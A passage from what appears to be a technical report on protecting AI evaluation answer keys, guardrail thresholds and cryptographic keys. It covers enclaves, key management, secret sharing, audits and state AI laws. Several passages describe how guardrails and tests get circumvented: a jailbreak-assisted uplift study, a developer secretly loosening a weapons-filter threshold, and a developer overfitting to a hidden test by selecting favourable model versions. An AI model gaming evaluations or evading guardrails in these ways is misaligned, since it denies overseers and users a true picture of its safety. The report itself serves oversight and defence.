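The participant can't tell that the fifth submission was better than the fourth. They will see only about 20 different replies, however many times they submit. This makes the voting attack much less effective, because few random submissions beat the previous best and the others reveal almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most with (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas the error of ordinary exact scores can grow with √k.

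They also took 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality and ranked them using a version that sets its own margin. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with only a few changes among the top ten, so this protection seems to do honest participants little harm. However, a team that makes a small but real improvement may not be told about it.

Someone with many accounts can collect separate replies on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so that organizers don't need to know who owns which account.

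The Ladder suits a public ranking, where only the best result matters. It is less suitable for a safety test, because a regulator wants to know how each released model did, including any that did worse than the one before. It may be simpler to run the safety test once per model and tell the developer only whether the model passed, which reveals at most one bit per model.

### When both sides have something to hide

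Limiting feedback protects the answers, but the developer of a hosted model still sees the questions. An evaluator could prevent this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. Rajore and colleagues compare five ways of handling this conflict.

| Arrangement | Who else can read the questions | Who else can read the weights | What the parties have to trust |
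|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends questions to a hosted model | The developer | Nobody | The developer, not to train on the questions |
| The evaluator runs a model with public weights | Nobody | Everyone | The evaluator, to report the true results |
| A third party runs the test | The third party | The third party | Its honesty and its security |
| An enclave runs the test | Nobody, if the enclave is sound | Nobody, if the enclave is sound | The chip, its maker and the software inside |
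| Both parties compute jointly on hidden data | Nobody | Nobody | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, that both follow the rules |

The last arrangement is secure multi-party computation. The developer's and evaluator's machines compute the result together by exchanging messages that look random, without revealing either side's data to the other. This method needs no special hardware, but both sides have to know the model's architecture.

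Rajore and colleagues timed the last three arrangements using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a test of 5,153 questions. An ordinary machine run by a third party took 0.0530 seconds per question, and an enclave took 0.0535, about 1% longer. Joint computation took 12.3 seconds. At those speeds, the whole test takes less than five minutes with either of the first two arrangements and about 17.5 hours with joint computation. Joint computation would also require the two machines to exchange 199 terabytes of data, or nearly 39 gigabytes per question.

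For the hospital's 200 dosing questions, joint computation with a model of that size would take about 40 minutes and nearly 8 terabytes of data. This is possible for a small test, but leading models are much larger. The enclave looks far more practical if the parties accept the weaknesses described earlier, such as its dependence on the chip maker.

### A double-blind test of a Gemini model

Trask and colleagues used the enclave arrangement in 2026 to test a closed commercial model with a closed set of questions. They call this a double-blind evaluation, because the developer doesn't see the prompts and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested only GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data.

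The model this time was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons had commissioned them under strict non-disclosure terms, and even its own working group members mostly hadn't seen them. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, handled the prompts and judged the answers. The enclave used software from OpenMined, a non-profit, and ran on a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

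The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for scoring.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the enclave's attestation and checks which software is running.
4. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
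5. Each sends its real code and data to the enclave.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided a program confirms that these call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then evaluated. A parallel test with Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The report on the pilot doesn't give the model's scores, so it is evidence that the procedure can work but not that the model is safe.

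Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose several gaps, the most serious of which concerns the sixth step. Gemini's code uses proprietary functions that aren't in any public library, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Hidden code that can write data outside the enclave could in principle copy the prompts, and attestation would show only that the code hadn't changed.

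Outsiders also can't verify the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it, because each build includes private signing keys and compiling the same source code won't produce an identical result. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and third parties have validated the build process, but outsiders still have to trust that Google built the software from the code it published.

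Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google developed the model, hosted it in the cloud and ran part of the system that was supposed to show AVERI that Google couldn't read the prompts, so AVERI had to trust Google for some of that protection.

The pilot still makes accidental contamination much less likely than sending prompts to an ordinary hosted service would, because the prompts never enter the logs from which Google might later draw training data. It is weaker evidence of protection against a developer determined to cheat. A stronger test would use another company's cloud, have someone independent verify the attestation, and run only code the evaluator can inspect.

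According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take longer than the computing. They also want to extend the method to many processors at once, which the largest models require. Even a perfect enclave wouldn't stop information about the test from leaking through the results. If Google tested a hundred versions of Gemini on the same prompts and received an exact score each time, it could still select a version that happened to do well on them.

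### Checking a test that nobody may read

Critics can object that outsiders cannot find mistakes in secret tests. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, found a scoring error in the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that runs and scores tests. The program marked only about 70% of the reference solutions to the MATH problems as correct. They worked with its developers to fix the error, and warn that some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. They could find the error because both the program and the solutions were public.

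Users find faults in the questions too. Anthropic omitted the airline section of τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, from its results for Claude Opus 4.6. The company had previously reported loopholes in that section's rules, and the public version of the test didn't yet include a fix.

An evaluator can publish the scoring program and keep only the questions and answers secret. Outsiders can then test the program on their own questions. The evaluator can also run its own answer key through the program before testing any model. This check would have exposed the fault in EleutherAI's program without revealing any answers.

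To find faulty questions, an evaluator can let an auditor choose some of the test's questions at random and check each one, as Rajore and colleagues describe. If only 95% of a large test's questions are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An auditor who finds no faults in 100 questions can therefore be fairly confident that more than 95% of the test is sound.

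Showing 100 of the 200 questions in the hospital's dosing test would reveal half of it, but the hospital could show fewer. If ten of the questions were faulty and a pharmacist from another hospital checked 40 at random, the pharmacist would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty question. The pharmacist would then know a fifth of the test and would have to keep those questions secret.

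A dishonest evaluator might show the auditor good questions but use bad ones in the real test. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish a commitment to each question before the auditor chooses which ones to inspect. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box: nobody else can see inside, and the evaluator can't change the contents but can later open the boxes the auditor picks. The developer also needs to know that the evaluator used the same questions in the real test. If the test runs in an enclave, the enclave can first check the questions against the commitments.

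Rajore and colleagues concede that an audit can still miss problems. Checking questions one at a time is a poor way to notice what a test leaves out. All the hospital's questions could be correct even if none covered doses for children. The hospital could publish the number of questions on each topic, which would let paediatricians spot the omission without seeing the questions.

An evaluator can also publish its questions once it has replaced them. Outsiders can then check the old results, although any correction may come too late to affect a decision. If the hospital did this with its dosing test, a developer that had lost the contract could at least find out whether the pharmacists had marked its model fairly.

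## Managing the cryptographic keys

If the hospital encrypts the answers to its dosing questions until it publishes the questions, it can store copies in several places and only has to protect a 32-byte key. The developer can do the same with its guardrail settings. But encrypting a file doesn't protect it if the key is in the same folder.

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57) is a guide to handling such keys that isn't specific to AI. Revision 5 of its first part, from May 2020, is the version in force. Barker and Barker (2025) drafted Revision 6, which adds a section on storing keys and covers newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. NIST took comments until 5 February 2026, and the draft was still the top item on its *Key Management* page in March. NIST may have finalised it since, so anyone who has to comply would need to check.

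### From generation to destruction

NIST distinguishes six states a key can be in. Suppose the hospital creates a key to encrypt the answers to this year's dosing tests.

| State | What the key is for | The hospital's key |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Nothing yet | The hospital has generated it but not approved it |
| Active | Encrypting and decrypting | It encrypts each new answer file this year |
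| Suspended | Nothing for now | A laptop is missing, and the hospital is checking whether it held a copy |
| Deactivated | Decrypting only | Next year it still opens this year's files |
| Compromised | At most, opening old files | Someone outside the hospital may have it |
| Destroyed | Nothing | The hospital has erased every copy but keeps a record that it existed |

The hospital can generate and store the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request but is designed not to release its keys. An administrator who copies the disk of the computer next to it doesn't get the key. But an intruder who takes over an account with permission to use the HSM can use it to decrypt the answers. The hospital should log every request and set off an alarm if someone opens the answers on a day without a test.

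Regularly replacing a key, known as rotation, limits how much a thief can open with it. If the hospital writes a test every month and changes the key every year, a stolen key opens at most twelve tests. NIST doesn't allow organisations to compute the new key from the old one, because a thief who had the old key and knew the method could do the same calculation.

If the hospital suspects a theft before the year is over, it should revoke the key. NIST defines this as making a notice available to tell everyone affected to stop using the key. The notice doesn't delete the thief's copy, and it has no effect on a machine that never receives it. If the hospital runs its own guardrail server, and the developer revokes a key while that server is offline, the server may still accept settings signed with the key. The developer could make the server renew its permission every day, but then an outage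 at the developer could stop the hospital's assistant.

Destroying a key means removing all traces of it, including backups. This makes every encrypted copy of the file unreadable, which is useful when copies are scattered across many machines, but it also makes it easy to lose a file by accident. If the hospital destroys the key and a developer that lost the contract then disputes its mark, the hospital can't show which answers it used. The hospital should keep a backup of the key, ideally in a second HSM, until the time for disputes has passed.

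NIST describes a key inventory, which records each key's owner, type, purpose and expiry date but not the key itself. If a stolen laptop held a key, the inventory shows which files the thief could open.

### Envelope encryption

A hardware security module (HSM) would encrypt an 8-gigabyte classifier slowly. Envelope encryption avoids this by encrypting the file with one key and encrypting that key with another. It usually has three levels.

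| Key | Developer's guardrail settings | Hospital's dosing test | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Encrypts the developer's key-encryption keys | Encrypts the hospital's key-encryption keys | Inside an HSM |
| Key-encryption key | One for all guardrail settings | One for all answer files | Stored in encrypted form, and decrypted only inside the HSM |
| Data key | One for version 14 of the settings | One for this month's answers | Stored in encrypted form next to its file |

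To store version 14 of its settings, the developer follows these steps:

1. It generates a random data key and encrypts the settings with it.
2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the key-encryption key for guardrails. NIST calls this key wrapping, and it also lets the HSM detect any change to the encrypted key.
3. It stores the encrypted settings and the encrypted data key together, and erases the unencrypted data key.

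When a guardrail server starts, it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM. If the server has permission, the HSM decrypts the key and returns it, and the server uses it to decrypt the settings.

The hospital can protect its answers in the same way, but it needs its own root key because it is hiding the answers from the developer too. If it is testing a Google model, for example, it would do better to keep that key outside Google's cloud.

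Envelope encryption also makes key rotation less work. If the developer has 20 versions of an 8-gigabyte classifier and changes the key-encryption key, it only has to re-encrypt 20 data keys, or 640 bytes, instead of 160 gigabytes. Re-encrypting the data keys doesn't help after a theft, because a thief who has the old key-encryption key and copies of the encrypted files and data keys can decrypt the files no matter what the developer does to its own copies. The developer should then use new data keys for future versions and assume that the thief has read the existing versions.

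### Separate keys and signed settings

If a developer encrypted both its guardrail settings and the answers to its internal tests with one key, every guardrail server could decrypt the answers. Using a separate key for each purpose limits what a break-in at one server exposes and lets the developer replace one key without disrupting everything else.

Signing requires a separate key. The developer signs a settings file with a private key, and each guardrail server checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. The developer could instead use a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a shared secret key, but then any server able to check a file could also forge one. For example, a hospital administrator who extracted the shared key could forge a file that sets a threshold of 1.00.

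The signature should cover the threshold, a version number, a hash of the classifier and the name of the deployment. The version number lets the server reject outdated settings. The hash lets it check that the threshold was set for the classifier it is running, since 0.70 may be sensible for one version of the classifier and too lax for the next. Without the deployment name, someone could copy a vetted laboratory's relaxed settings onto the hospital's server.

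A signature shows only that someone with the private key approved the file. If an engineer can sign whatever they like, the server will accept a bad threshold as long as the signature is valid.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

When the guardrail runs in an enclave, the developer's key service can require the chip's signed statement of which software is running (an attestation) before it releases a data key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties model weights to approved hardware. OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it provides little information about how well the method would withstand an attack.

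In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose stricter rules for the most valuable AI models. They want each AI chip to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read. They acknowledge that commercial chips don't yet meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory.

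The key service also needs a list of software approved to receive keys. An engineer who can add to the list can write a program that prints the threshold and approve it to receive the key. The developer should therefore protect the list as carefully as the key. The developer must also update the list before each software release, or the new version won't be able to open its settings.

### Requiring two people

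Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one rogue engineer, or someone with a single stolen account, to misuse a key. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this especially for operations on the most capable models and the keys that protect them. For operations on model weights, at least one of the two people must have the highest level of vetting. NIST, whose control they build on, suggests rotating these duties to make collusion less likely, and warns that waiting for a second approval can cause dangerous delays in an emergency.

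For a guardrail, the developer could require two approvals to loosen a threshold but let one engineer on duty tighten it, with a colleague reviewing the change the next day. This would allow a quick response to a new jailbreak, although a mistake could block a hospital's legitimate requests for a day. The second approver also has to see the specific change, such as "Threshold for chemical weapons: 0.70 to 0.90", because they are less likely to question a request described as a "routine settings update".

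Approval systems rely on software to count the approvals, and an administrator might be able to bypass that software. Secret sharing builds the requirement into the key. It splits the key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. (NIST's entry for "key share" has a misprint that requires k to be at least n. The entry for "split knowledge" gives it correctly as at most n.)

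The cryptographer Adi Shamir's method hides the secret in an equation. To let any two of three people recover the secret 7, the hospital chooses a random slope, say 5, and calculates

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 22 becomes 5.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Chief pharmacist | 2 | 17 | 0 |
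| Outside auditor | 3 | 22 | 5 |

Suppose the chief pharmacist is on holiday. The other two can work out the slope from their shares:

(5 − 12) / (3 − 1) = −7 / 2.

Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 12 − 5 × 1 = 7.

The head of security can't do this alone, because a share of 12 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 5, but also a secret of 8 with a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, so if the hospital chose the slope at random, all 17 are still equally likely. For a real key, the hospital would use a prime number larger than any 32-byte value, which leaves far too many possible secrets to guess.

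Shamir's method doesn't detect a wrong share. If the auditor submits 6 instead of 5, the calculation returns 15 as the secret, with no error message. The hospital can catch this by checking that the recovered key opens a test file. It also has to trust the computer that combines the shares, which briefly holds the complete key in memory. Some schemes avoid assembling the key by having each holder use their share separately, which NIST's definition of split knowledge also allows.

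Secret sharing therefore seems best suited to backing up a root key, which people may need once in several years. For daily work, an HSM that requires two approvals is more practical and never has to reveal the key. If two shareholders of the key leave the hospital with copies of their shares, the hospital should replace the key itself, because new shares of the same key wouldn't stop the old ones from working.

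### What Anthropic discloses

In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic describes two-party control over access to model weights. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key (a small device that proves their identity) and give a reason for the request. A second person then has to approve it, and the permission expires automatically. The physical key makes a stolen password much less useful, and the time limit reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment.

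Anthropic also requires signed commits in the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. A commit is a recorded change to a file, and the signature ties it to its author's key. Some changes need additional reviews, and designated teams own the most critical files. The company uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but a person should still review any change to the guardrails around Claude.

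These measures would also protect thresholds and answer files, but Anthropic describes them as protection for weights and the surrounding infrastructure. Its report doesn't describe how the company manages keys for guardrail settings or tests. Anthropic may have unpublished rules for this, and other developers may have published theirs. Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so its controls did not apply everywhere, at least in 2025. A customer could ask whether two-party control covers threshold changes and who can grant exceptions.

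### Why limits on outgoing data don't protect answers

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data work because model weights are so large. In 2025, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and said that setting them up forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It didn't publish the limit, so the table uses an assumed limit of 10 megabytes per second.

| Secret | Size | Time to copy out |
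|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 28 hours |
| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | About 13 minutes |
| Answer file | 1 megabyte | 0.1 seconds |
| Probe | 400 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| Cryptographic key | 32 bytes | About 3 millionths of a second |

A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that fills the connection for 28 hours, but almost no chance of noticing one that lasts a tenth of a second. To make copying the answer file take 28 hours too, the developer would have to reduce the limit to 10 bytes per second, or 864 kilobytes a day. If an answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, the hospital's 20,000 daily requests alone produce 80 megabytes, far more than this limit allows. Even at 10 bytes per second, a thief could copy a cryptographic key in about three seconds.

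Thiergart and colleagues state this condition explicitly. Their cap on outgoing data assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where this isn't true. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND on protecting the techniques behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that small but valuable ideas lack a natural "size defense" and that some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A guardrail threshold can leak in the same ways.

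Their main solution is compartmentalization, or limiting how many people and machines have the secret. The hospital could keep the answers on one scoring computer that receives a model's responses and returns only a total score. Each pharmacist who writes questions would see only their own, and nobody would have the full file on a laptop.

The hospital could also make leaks easier to trace. Anthropic's security measures include honeypots, which are fake targets that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The hospital could leave a decoy answer file on its network and investigate anyone who opens it. If several people need the real file, the hospital could add a few unscored questions about invented drugs to each copy and vary the doses between copies. If a model later gives the doses from one copy, that copy or text taken from it probably reached the model.

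### RAND's levels and the newer standards

Many discussions of AI security use a scale from a 2024 RAND report, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's company, Irregular, says the report covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Three documents from 2026 build on the scale, most recently RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*.

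| Document | What it protects | Against whom | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues, 2024 | Model weights | Five levels, from ordinary criminals to states | 38 types of attack and a benchmark for each level |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The most capable models, their inputs and outputs, and related research | The most capable states (SL5) | Draft of the requirements that take longest to prepare |
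| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, July 2026 | Techniques and know-how | Five levels, as in 2024 | 44 types of attack and a benchmark for each level |
| RAND, August 2026 | Model weights | Organised cybercrime and insiders (SL3) | 262 controls that take six to 12 months to introduce |

None of these documents focuses on guardrail settings or tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest, because they cover secrets that people can remember. Their definition might include a new way of training a classifier. But it would probably exclude an answer file, because it leaves out raw datasets, and a threshold, because that is a setting rather than a technique.

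Some of the requirements transfer easily. At the second level, developers keep weights only on servers and never on laptops, and an evaluator could adopt the same rule for answer files now. At the fifth level, Thiergart and colleagues want shielded rooms, two people present at all times and no outside network connections. Those measures make little sense for a threshold that the hospital can roughly infer from the refusals it receives. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers doesn't reach the fifth level even for weights.

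Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer may choose different levels for different secrets. A developer could reasonably protect classifier files and answer keys at the third level, since it covers insiders, and thresholds at a lower level. The private key that signs guardrail settings should have at least as much protection as the classifier, because someone who steals it may be able to loosen every guardrail that relies on it.

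### When a secret may have leaked

Suppose the developer sees that an engineer's account opened the guardrail settings and an internal test at 3 a.m., and the engineer says they were asleep. This checklist follows general security practice.

1. **Save the logs.** Copy them to a system the account can't reach, and discuss the incident somewhere the intruder can't read.
2. **Block access.** Suspend the account and the keys it could use. If suspending a key would switch off a guardrail, move the servers to a replacement key first.
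3. **List what the intruder could open.** Use the key inventory, and count from the earliest possible date of the break-in, not the date someone noticed it.
4. **Check for changes.** Compare every running threshold, classifier and list of approved software with a trusted copy.
5. **Close the way in.** A new key on a machine that the intruder still controls will leak too.
6. **Replace what leaked.** The table below shows what this involves.
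7. **Tell the people affected.** Operators need to know if their guardrail was weaker than promised, and anyone who relies on a test needs to know which scores are in doubt.
8. **Watch for use of the secret.** Look for accounts that suddenly get fewer refusals and for models whose scores jump.

| What leaked | What to do | What this can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Replace it at once and re-encrypt the files | The thief can still open copies made earlier |
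| Signing key | Revoke it and sign the current settings with a new one | Servers may already have accepted forged settings |
| Threshold | Confirm that nobody changed it, and reset it if useful | The new value will probably be close to the old one |
| Classifier | Switch to a spare or retrain, which can take days with testing and deployment | Attacks that the thief prepared on the old one may still work |
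| Answer file | Retire the questions and write new ones | A model that has trained on the answers may keep them |

The answer file is the hardest to replace, since the hospital's pharmacists may need weeks to write and check 200 new dosing questions. The evaluator should therefore find out what leaked before retiring a test. If a thief took a laptop with an encrypted copy of the dosing answers, and the HSM's logs show no request to decrypt their data key since the laptop last held them in readable form, the thief has only scrambled text. This doesn't hold if the laptop also kept an unencrypted copy or the data key itself, which is why the steps for storing a file end with erasing that key.

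If only some of the questions leak, the hospital may be able to keep the rest. Suppose an outside pharmacist who checked 40 of the 200 questions emails them to the wrong address. The hospital can drop those 40 and keep using the other 160 if they still cover the same topics. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the score would rise only from 2.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The hospital would also have to rescore earlier models on the same 160 questions to make their scores comparable.

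## Letting auditors and regulators check what stays secret

Signed settings and two-person approval can stop an engineer from loosening a guardrail without permission, but they don't help if the developer itself decides to loosen it. Suppose the developer raises the chemical weapons threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 because customers keep complaining about refusals. The hospital's pharmacists get more of their questions answered but can't tell whether the developer improved the classifier or relaxed the threshold, and anyone who gets a weapons request through won't report it.

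An auditor can detect some changes to a guardrail without knowing its threshold. With the developer's consent, the auditor could keep 1,000 harmful prompts private and send them to the live service every month from accounts the developer can't identify. If the guardrail blocked 930 of them in January and only 850 in June, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. But raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 might change only a few verdicts, and the auditor's accounts wouldn't reveal a change that applied only to other customers. Somebody outside the developer has to see the settings to rule out such changes.

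### Four levels of access

The table lists suggested access for each outside party, based on how much harm a leak of each value would do and what that party needs to check.

| Value | Public | Operator | Auditor under a confidentiality agreement | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How the developer chose it, and average error rates | Error rates on its own traffic, and notice of changes | The number and every past change | The auditor's findings, and the number on request |
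| Classifier parameters | Training method and test results | Version number | Tests on the developer's machines, but no copy | The same as the auditor |
| Answer key | Topics and scoring program | Scores | A random sample of questions and answers | The full key only if it has to settle a dispute |
| Cryptographic key | Which kinds of secret it protects | Nothing more | The key inventory and access logs | The same as the auditor |

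The auditor gets the threshold because a leak would do little harm and small changes to the threshold are hard to detect without knowing its value. A leaked classifier would do much more harm, but the auditor mainly needs to know how the classifier scores particular prompts, and can test this on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

With an answer key, the evaluator decides who sees what, and each extra reader makes the test a little less secret. Nobody outside the developer needs to see a cryptographic key, because its 32 random bytes reveal nothing about how well the developer protects it. The access logs are more useful, since they might show that 40 people used the key last month.

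### Anthropic's redacted safeguards report

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it is still refining. The first two are common reasons for secrecy, but the third is weaker because an auditor may want to question exactly those unfinished analyses.

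The public version still contains many results, but readers can't check some of the most important points behind them.

| What Anthropic discloses | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|
| The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions, or the model's answers to them, in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | Whether the other 35.4% were safe to let through |
| They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | Whether those 25 questions resemble what a real attacker would ask |
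| The system it was about to release blocked 98.3% of an earlier set of successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older system | Whether the live system has the same settings |
| The live classifiers are smaller than the ones in its public challenge, with a lower target for false positives | Their size, the target and the thresholds |
| It has documented how its safeguards work in partners' environments | The documentation, which it withholds "for confidentiality reasons" |

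Anthropic says it didn't expect to block all of WMDP, because the test deliberately leaves out the most dangerous questions. This is plausible, but an auditor could check it by reading a sample of the questions that got through.

One experiment in the report shows how a developer can publish a result without the dangerous details. Anthropic asked 24 people with a science background but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. A third had only the internet, a third also had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, while those with the unguarded model did significantly better. Readers can judge this design without seeing the jailbreak. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit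 from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

Even with the unredacted report, an auditor might not be able to settle whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic says a numerical target for robustness is difficult to set, so it interprets its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" to the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met the standard. An auditor with full access could check the facts but would still have to decide what counts as significant.

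Other developers do no better on independent oversight. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, Anthropic got 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median was 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. They also warn that when a company revises its framework without explaining the changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging a change to a secret threshold, and they may not even know that it changed.

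### What the law lets outsiders see

Four recent sets of rules deal with redacted safety documents, and they differ on who may read the full versions.

| Rules | Who has a stated right to unredacted documents | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, from developers that signed the Code | Summaries with sensitive details removed |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody outside the developer | Redacted documents, with reasons |
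| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody yet, though the state can make further rules | Redacted documents, with reasons |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The independent auditor | The developer's published documents and the audit results |

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for what deployers must be told and what regulators may see. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output, but it doesn't expressly require them to disclose guardrail settings. Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to protect trade secrets, including source code. Trade secrecy therefore restricts what regulators may pass on more than what they may see. Article 92 also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself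 or appoint independent experts to do so.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories have to give the AI Office their safety frameworks. Under the Code, these should be unredacted. When signatories publish summaries, they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

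The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the safety documents they have to publish. They may redact to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law doesn't give the state or an auditor a right to read that information. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late amendments removed a requirement that developers undergo independent audits starting in 2030.

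Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law instead protects these summaries by exempting them from public records requests and limiting access to staff who need to know.

California's law offers two other ways to uncover a loosened guardrail. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that secretly relaxed its weapons filter would risk breaking the law if it claimed the filter was unchanged. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks may also tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and the developer may not punish them for doing so. However, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts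 with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for models that the Department of War uses.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains almost the same redaction clause. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an earlier version also let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The amended text omits both provisions, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor has signed the final version.

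The governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first in any US state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

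According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Deciding whether a threshold of 0.70 is safe is a separate judgment.

The California and New York laws don't mention guardrail thresholds. In them, "thresholds" are levels of dangerous capability, and "model weights" are those of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would normally exclude a small classifier. But large developers must describe in a framework how they reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. If a developer's framework promises not to loosen a weapons filter without a review, breaking that promise can cost up to $1 million in California, but a developer that never made the promise may be free to loosen the filter. Regulators and customers who care about thresholds should therefore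 check whether the framework covers changes to them.

### Committing to a threshold

An annual audit can also miss a temporary change. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 in February and restores it in November, an auditor who visits in December will find it at 0.70. The developer can rule out some kinds of cheating by publishing a commitment, a value that binds it to a particular threshold without revealing that threshold.

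A developer that publishes a hash of its threshold so that auditors and regulators can check it also reveals the threshold to attackers. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the original text, but an attacker can hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. This takes a laptop well under a second.

The developer can fix this by adding a random value:

c = H(τ ‖ r)

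Here τ is the threshold, r is a random 256-bit number, H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one value after the other. The developer publishes c and keeps τ and r secret. An attacker who guesses that the threshold is 0.70 can't test the guess without also guessing r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Suppose the developer publishes c on 1 February, when the threshold is 0.70. In December, it gives the auditor τ and r, and the auditor recomputes the hash. If the hash matches c, the developer did commit to 0.70 in February. To claim that it had committed to 0.90, the developer would have needed two different pairs of threshold and random value with the same hash. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding them would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

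A useful scheme needs a few more rules:

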